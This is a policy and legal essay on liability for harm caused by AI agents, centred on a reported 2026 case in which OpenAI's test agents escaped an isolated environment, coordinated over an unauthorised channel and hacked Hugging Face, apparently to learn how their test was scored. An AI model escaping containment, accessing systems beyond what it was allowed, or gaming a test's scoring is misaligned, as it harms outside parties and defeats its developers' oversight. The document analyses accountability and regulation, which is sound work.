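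Just-culture rules suit air traffic controllers and nurses, who make many quick decisions under pressure and whose errors often go unseen unless they report them. An executive who decides over several months to postpone a sea wall has time to take advice, so there is less reason to excuse her. Documents usually record what she decided, so punishing her is also less likely to keep errors hidden.

At TEPCO, employees had calculated how high a tsunami could be and told their superiors, so fear of reporting was not the main problem. Protecting employees who raise a warning is compatible with punishing executives who ignore it, and a company needs both. But an executive who becomes liable on hearing bad news may arrange not to hear it. The *Park* doctrine reduces that temptation, because ignorance is no defence for someone with the authority to find out.

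## Who answers when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human supervision. When one causes harm, the people who built or deployed it can say that it chose the harmful act without being told to, an excuse that bankers and reactor operators don't have.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this excuse is sometimes sound. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance. If it works as designed, the operator is responsible for how she uses it, and if it doesn't, the maker is responsible for the fault. But a learning machine changes its own rules with experience, so eventually neither the maker nor the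 operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither is responsible. Society could accept this gap or give up such machines, but he thought giving them up was unrealistic.

People may knowingly choose to run a machine whose behavior they can't predict. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that the blame for others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They see the real problem as machines that run at an unacceptable level of risk.

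A defender of Matthias could reply that this makes developers responsible for taking a risk, not for the harm. If two companies run equally dangerous tests and only one causes a disaster, both deserve the same blame for taking the risk. Civil courts mostly treat the two differently, since only one has victims to compensate. But holding companies responsible for the risk is enough for deterrence, and an inspector can do that before anything goes wrong.

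### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the debate has confused several problems. Suppose a public agency uses an AI system that wrongly denies a family's benefits claim.

| Gap | Meaning | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for the harm | Every official followed a reasonable procedure |
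| Moral accountability | The people who built or used the system can't explain its behaviour to those it affects | The caseworker can't tell the family why the system refused |
| Public accountability | Citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies | The minister can't tell parliament how the system decides |
| Active responsibility | The people who build or run the system don't recognise their own duty to prevent harm | The engineers assume that caseworkers will catch any errors |

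These gaps need different remedies. Better records might let the caseworker explain the refusal, but they would not make anyone guilty. Compensation is separate from both, because strict liability does not depend on blame.

### How responsibility spreads along the supply chain

Matthias wrote about a maker and an operator, but a modern AI agent usually involves more parties. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy drugs. A pharmacist tells it to cut costs, it negotiates with a supplier's agent, and the two agents agree on a cheaper drug that harms some patients.

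| Party | What it controls | Its likely excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model is trained and what it refuses to do | It did not know that anyone would use the model to buy drugs |
| Application builder | The agent's tools and permissions | Its software worked, and the model's judgement failed |
| Hospital | Whether to use the agent and who checks its orders | It relied on the builder's assurances |
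| Pharmacist | The instruction | She asked only for lower costs |
| Supplier | Its own agent's offers | The hospital's agent accepted the offer |

Each excuse is partly true. The victims can sue several of these parties at once, and the defendants can then sue one another, according to The Indian Express's survey of legal opinion on AI breaches.

Contracts often determine who bears the loss. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko expects the company that operates an agent to be fully liable even if someone else supplied the model, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. He warns that suing the vendor afterwards rarely works because the disclaimers in its contract tend to hold. If he is right, the operator pays and the developer loses very little, even though the developer knows most about the model's faults and is best placed to fix them.

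Testing an AI model can also involve more than one company. Meta said in 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Meta attributed the hack to Irregular, an outside firm that had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta trained the model and Irregular ran the test, so each could try to blame the other.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

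Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its fuller account on 26 August, OpenAI said several models had taken part, mainly an unreleased research model, and called the incident a "warning shot".

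METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent review the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they wanted the answers.

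The damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their task, so it held nearly every position in the supply chain. That makes the breach a much easier case than the hospital's. Perhaps no single agent was necessary for the attack, but the number of agents hardly matters legally because one company answers for all 700. If 700 customers had each run one agent, Hugging Face would have faced the same difficulty as the DES victims, who could not tell which company's pills had harmed them.

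### Was OpenAI negligent?

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, doubts that Hugging Face could easily prove that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules against such conduct and tried to isolate the test. Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI should not have reduced the safeguards. But Weil thinks it is unclear whether reducing them was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits it could expect from testing a less constrained model (*Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*).

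OpenAI's supervision of the test looks easier to criticise. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. These allegations are still unproven, but if OpenAI failed for days to notice that the hacking agents it was testing were attacking someone, it would have a hard time arguing that it watched them with reasonable care.

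OpenAI could also argue that nobody had foreseen such a breach. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks this defence will soon stop working, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Once one accident has happened, another is foreseeable. California's complaint describes a further escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but nobody stopped the training run for two more hours. A court would find it much easier to call that delay careless, because an automatic stop is an obvious precaution and the danger was by then well known.

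Following common practice would not necessarily protect a developer. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So OpenAI doesn't rebut a claim of negligence by replying to California that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

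Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has examined what tort law can require of AI developers, most recently in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* (2026). In a 2024 report for RAND, he and two colleagues concluded that American law already exposes developers to large claims, especially if their safety practices fall behind the best in the industry. They also stressed how uncertain the outcomes are and how much they may vary between states. Liability for falling behind gives developers some reason to copy their most careful rivals, but it gives the most careful developer less reason to improve. A jury also has to learn what the best practices are, mostly from documents the defendant holds.

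Even a successful claim might recover little. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most of Hugging Face's costs were probably of that kind. Hugging Face's report also identified two flaws in its systems that the agents had used. If a court put 20% of the fault on Hugging Face for those flaws and its losses were $10 million, OpenAI would owe $8 million.

### An agent is not an employee

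If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be vicariously liable, even if it had hired and trained him carefully. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee or somebody in a similar position. An AI system currently has no legal duties to break, so it cannot commit a wrong for which OpenAI would be vicariously liable.

A legislature could change that by giving AI systems duties. Weil thinks OpenAI would then probably be liable for this breach, because the agents were pursuing the goal it had set them. He compares the agents to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

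The usual requirement that a wrong be connected to the job would excuse AI developers in the worst cases. A company would be liable when its agent cheated on an assigned test, but perhaps not when the agent broke into a power grid to pursue a goal of its own that it had acquired during training. To cover those cases, a legislature would have to drop the requirement for AI.

### The case for strict liability

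Weil prefers strict liability. American courts already apply it to activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. He thinks the most advanced AI development belongs in the same category, and he points to the breach, in which OpenAI's precautions failed even though they were "not obviously careless".

Under strict liability, the developer of a hacking agent, rather than a court, has to work out how to test it carefully, and the developer has better information than any jury. It also has to consider whether a test is worth running at all. Suppose a test is worth $10 million to the developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, would do $15 million of harm to other people on average. A careful developer would run the test under negligence, because it would pay for none of that harm, but would cancel it under strict liability, because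 it would expect to lose $5 million.

In the same example, suppose the test would also reveal faults whose repair saves the public $20 million. Society would gain $15 million overall, but the developer would still expect to lose $5 million and would cancel the test. This is a serious objection in the Hugging Face case, because developers test models for hacking ability partly to find out how dangerous they are.

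Weil's rule is part of the answer. The developer would also be strictly liable for harm after release, so if the faults were in its own model, repairing them would save it the $20 million and the test would pay for itself. But the developer would get no such benefit if the test mainly helped other companies learn to defend themselves, or if the faults could cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

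Existing doctrine is also narrower than Weil's proposal. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the law limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to physical harm, but Hugging Face lost data and staff time. Courts would also have to decide which activity is dangerous, which is harder for AI than for blasting because the same model can summarise emails or attack a hospital. The wild animal rule fits a hacking agent in a test better than an ordinary chatbot.

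Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, notes that some lawyers object to the principle and would rather ask whether the developer was negligent or the accident was unavoidable. Making a careful company pay for an unavoidable accident may seem unfair, but otherwise the loss falls on a victim who had even less control over the agent and gained nothing from the test.

In the hospital example, strict liability would also need a rule for deciding which party pays. Weil supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer pay when an AI does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, unless a user or an intermediary intended the conduct or was careless about it. The developer would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the hospital had been careless. Weil also wants developers to carry insurance from the time they start using a model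 internally. A requirement that began only at release would not have covered this breach.

### Hacking laws require intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under it over its agent's attack on Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988, disabling thousands of computers.

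The two cases differ in intent. Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but mistakenly let it copy itself too quickly. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, even if he had not intended the damage. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Calo doubts that prosecutors could win a criminal case. He thinks they would need to show at least recklessness, which he describes as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would happen.

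No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks into a computer system without human instruction. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had accessed customers' Amazon accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that act without instruction. Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 does not deal clearly with someone who carelessly or recklessly releases a dangerous system.

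The hacking laws therefore work best against a person who deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. They work poorly against accidents, which they were never meant to cover, and a well-known company is more likely to cause a catastrophe by accident than on purpose.

### Two lawsuits, neither by the victim

Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Weil observes that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were missing, since OpenAI had identified itself, described its own decisions in public and could afford to pay. But companies in the same industry depend on one another, and in September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.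 The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if victims have good commercial reasons not to sue.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought it important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI, including its agents, from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation. It doesn't seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

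LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation, so only staff who noticed warning signs could have been wilfully blind to them.

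The suit also cites Assembly Bill 316, a California law in force since January 2026. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out Matthias's excuse in California's courts, but a plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, including knowledge where the law requires it. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the fault.

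LASST also has to show that it may sue, since nobody hacked it. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which since 2004 has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time resisting an insurer's policy, but the court excluded the cost of the lawsuit itself. Assembly Bill 316 raises a related difficulty because it applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so LASST would have to count its diverted resources as that harm.

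California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having lost anything. On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

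Public nuisance law is well suited to rare disasters because a court can order a company to reduce a danger before it causes one. Californian cities and counties used it against lead paint makers, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing the hazard from homes. It may be harder to persuade a judge that a company's internal tests are a public nuisance when most of them have harmed nobody.

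Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, or 0.4% of what Hugging Face had asked for. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading safety claim as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum. No court had ruled on the claims in either suit by mid-November.

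### A proof that nobody can be accountable?

A preprint of April 2026, *The Accountability Horizon*, claims that some groups of humans and AI agents make accountability mathematically impossible. It sets four conditions for a legitimate way of assigning responsibility:

1. People are responsible only for outcomes they helped to cause.
2. Nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could have foreseen.
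3. At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to the whole, with nothing left over.

The preprint argues that no method can meet all four conditions once the agents' combined autonomy passes a threshold and the humans and agents keep influencing each other. The conflict comes mainly from the second and fourth conditions. As agents act more independently, people can foresee less of what happens, so the share of responsibility each person can be assigned shrinks. If three people could have foreseen 20%, 15% and 10% of an outcome, their shares add up to at most 45%, and the other 55% is assigned to nobody.

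Courts don't need all four conditions to hold someone liable. Strict liability doesn't require the second, at least in this form. Even in negligence, a defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, so if an escape from the test was foreseeable, nobody at OpenAI needed to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Courts don't require the fourth condition either. They leave some losses with the victims, and under joint and several liability they can make one defendant pay all the damages.

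The theorem therefore applies at most to moral blame, where it resembles the responsibility voids that Braham and van Hees found in committees. It is also a reason to be wary of laws that tie a developer's liability closely to what it could predict. Under such laws, developers would be liable for less as their agents became harder to predict, which would reward them for building the most dangerous agents.

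### Agents that nobody owns

These rules all depend on the victim being able to find out whose agent did the harm. For five days in July, Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it. Its investigators had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions without identifying the model, and they learned which model it was only because OpenAI came forward. A less scrupulous company, or a foreign intelligence agency, might have said nothing.

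Some agents may have no owner that victims can find. Someone could set up an agent anonymously, give it cryptocurrency to rent servers and then disappear. The victims might then be able to sue only the company that hosts the agent or the developer of the publicly downloadable model it runs on. If an agent instead copied itself beyond its developer's reach, the developer would still be an obvious defendant.

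One remedy is to give each agent an identifier linked to a person or company, like a car's number plate. Hosting companies could refuse to run unregistered agents. This would help after accidents, but criminals would remove or fake the identifiers. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers from a levy on motor insurers. AI developers could finance a similar fund for ownerless agents. It would compensate victims of moderate harms but do little to deter whoever released the agent.

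A more radical proposal is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, so that it could own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not pursue it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

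Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that humans could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose an agent with $10,000 in assets does $10 million of damage. If the agent alone is liable, the victims recover 0.1% of their losses and its developer pays nothing. An agent with legal personality could shield its developer much as subsidiaries shielded the owners of polluting chemical plants after the *Bestfoods* ruling. Requiring the agent to carry insurance would reduce the problem, but a legislature could just as easily require the developer to buy it.

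In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend some rights for AI systems as a way to protect humans. They argue that a system with its own goals and nothing to lose might see conflict with humans as its best option, whereas one that could own property and make binding contracts would gain more from cooperation. Their argument assumes that the system values what it could buy and could not take the same things by force. Even if they are right, these rights would not help the victims of an agent that had no money.

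A legislature can also impose duties on AI agents without necessarily granting them rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this approach, under which the law would treat AI agents as "legal actors" that must obey certain laws. An agent could then commit a legal wrong even if it owned nothing, and that wrong would supply the missing step in a vicarious liability claim against its developer. For an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face, this would achieve most of what legal personhood is meant to achieve, while leaving a company that can pay responsible for the damages.

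## Laws and bills on catastrophic harm from AI

Courts have to rely mostly on old laws about hacking, negligence and nuisance in cases about AI agents. Legislators can act before a catastrophe happens, and by December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed new laws. The state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but they don't settle who pays after a disaster. Prison terms and heavy damages appear mostly in bills that Congress has not passed.

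| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who answers, and for what | To whom, and with what penalty | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, for following a published safety plan and reporting incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Before |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, for assessing and reducing large-scale risks | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Before |
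| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Makers of defective products, including software, for injuries and damage to private property | Injured people; full compensation | After |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Before |
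| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill in Congress | Developers and operators, for hacking by their agents | Criminal and civil courts; prison, damages or an order to stop | Mainly after |
| CLAIM Act | Draft bill | Developers, for harm their agents do | Injured third parties; damages | After |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Leading developers, for reporting incidents and obeying orders to shut a model down | Department of Homeland Security; up to $20 million per violation | Before |
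| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | Developers, for testing their models and submitting to outside evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request; suspension of the model | Before |
| Bernie Sanders's proposal | Proposal | Anyone who develops superintelligence | Criminal courts; 20 years in prison | Before |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Six technology companies, for internal controls and outside audits | Nobody; no legal penalty | Before |

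### Plans and reports in three states

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few can afford. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident, such as one involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

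The threshold of 50 casualties is tiny compared with a global catastrophe, but SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July breach of Hugging Face injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not if the deception happens during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that the law did not require it to report the breach. The company had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

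New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to a tenth of those amounts. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law follows those in California and New York, and Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass something similar, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

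None of this gives victims a new right to damages. They still have to sue under ordinary negligence law, where the plans and reports may help them.

### Europe's fines and its product law

The EU's AI Act is similar to the state laws but has much larger fines. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be 3% of that revenue, or $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

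A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm from products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The maker of a faulty component is liable too, so a patient harmed by a hospital's AI agent could claim against both the company that built the agent and the one that trained its faulty model.

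The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A similar presumption would suit a laboratory that hides its records after an outbreak. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

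But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A model that escapes from an internal test may fall outside the directive because its developer has not yet put it on the market.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, partly to fill such gaps. It would have covered negligence claims and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's breach of duty caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose claims fall outside the product rules therefore depend on national negligence law, which varies among the 27 member states.

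### What Congress might add

The American hacking statute may not reach a company whose agent broke in by itself, a question that Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, treat as open. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose to answer it with the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two standards:

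- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable, criminally as well as civilly, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

In a case like the Hugging Face breach, knowledge would be easy to prove, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence claim, but the bill adds the threat of prison. Murphy says it would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Prosecutors would presumably still have to work out which executive was responsible, unless the law also made companies name one in advance, as British banks must. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped somebody make a biological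 virus.

Hawley's earlier bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, is broader. It would classify AI systems as products, so people could sue over any defective system that harmed them. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, foreign developers would have to name a representative in the United States who could receive a lawsuit. That would help with one of the obstacles Missouri met when it sued China, though the representative would have no duty to pay the damages.

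In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A right to sue does little when the developer can't pay the damages, so bills like this need to be combined with compulsory insurance to deal with the worst cases.

Other proposals would let the government act before any harm occurs. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on the company while it can still change what it does. The negotiators also want the government to be able to block unsafe models.

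Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power of this kind. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. To block the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge.

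The word "imminent" narrows the draft more than either number does. A model with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster does an expected $20 billion of harm a year, twenty times the threshold, yet few judges would call the disaster imminent. Still, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because in June the Trump administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the same subject.

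Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest. He has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. He also planned a bill to pause AI development more broadly, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Punishing people for building the system avoids the problem that no court may survive to punish them for the disaster. But prosecutors would need a definition they could apply while the system is still in training, when even its developers may not know how capable it will be.

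The White House has preferred a pledge, an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord might still have some indirect legal force, because a company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it could face a claim for misleading the public.

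### How a safety report becomes evidence

The duties to plan and report may matter most in a later lawsuit. Suppose a developer publishes a plan in March promising that a person will watch every test of a model's hacking ability. In May an AI agent escapes from a test, and the developer reports it to the state. In June an engineer tells the attorney general that nobody watches the tests at night. In August another agent escapes at 3 a.m. and shuts down a hospital's computers.

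The hospital's lawyers can now use the plan to show what the developer thought was a reasonable precaution. The May report shows that the developer knew an escape was possible, so it can't call the August escape unforeseeable. The engineer's statement shows that the developer had dropped the precaution. Without these records, the hospital would know only that its computers had failed.

Whistleblowers are particularly useful because they know which documents to ask for. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team or a contractor who found the same danger would have to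 rely on more general employment law. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect a wider group, including contractors.

A company that reports an AI incident creates evidence against itself, which a rival can avoid by keeping quiet. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this is a weakness of the Secure AI Development Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require developers to test advanced models before release but leave incident reporting voluntary. Denmark solved a similar problem in aviation by making reports compulsory and protecting the air traffic controllers who made them.

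California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries. That may encourage companies to be frank, but victims cannot simply ask the state for a report, and other developers learn less from a summary. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked senators in September for more public reporting of incidents. One compromise would be to publish the technical facts quickly and keep the company's analysis of its own mistakes confidential for a time. Courts should always be able to obtain the raw records. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to preserve those records, including the model itself, according to Lieu's office.

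### Friendly auditors and small fines

Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but if the developer also chooses the evaluator, one who reports an imminent danger may not get next year's contract.

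There is good evidence that auditors' independence matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with several hundred polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

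An AI audit is harder to check than an audit of a chimney's emissions, because nobody can re-measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Only a few organisations have the skill to audit AI models, so assigning them at random would make less difference than it did in Gujarat. But without any new science, a levy on developers could pay evaluators through a public fund, and the Commerce Department could choose them.

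The fines are also small. If a month of extra tests would delay a model that earns $200 million a month, a $1 million fine would cost the developer 0.5% as much as the delay. Prosecutors might count several violations, and bad publicity could hurt the developer more than the fine, but a fine that size will not be enough by itself to make the developer run the tests.

SB 53 also lets each developer write its own plan, so a developer that promises little is unlikely to violate its plan. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to violate, whereas the hospital's lawyers could build a case on the promise to watch every test. The law would be stronger if a regulator could reject vague plans.

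### Should a safety report buy immunity?

Some bills would go further and make compliance a defence. SB 3444, a 2026 bill in Illinois, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, according to a *Wired* article reproduced by SoylentNews. The company said the approach focused on the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill does not appear to have passed.

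It could have let a careless developer pay nothing if its model did $1.1 billion of property damage, though the same developer would have had to pay for all of the damage if the total had been $900 million. Even a company rich enough to pay would have had less reason to prevent the larger disaster. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a safety group, said 90% of people his group had polled in Illinois opposed such an exemption.

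The general idea of granting immunity is easier to defend than that bill. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a 2025 report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity as a "carrot" that a government can offer in return for audits and disclosure. A company that doesn't fear a lawsuit has less reason to hide information. Under an early version of California's SB 813, which took a similar approach, private bodies licensed by the state would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries. That bill does not appear to have become law either.

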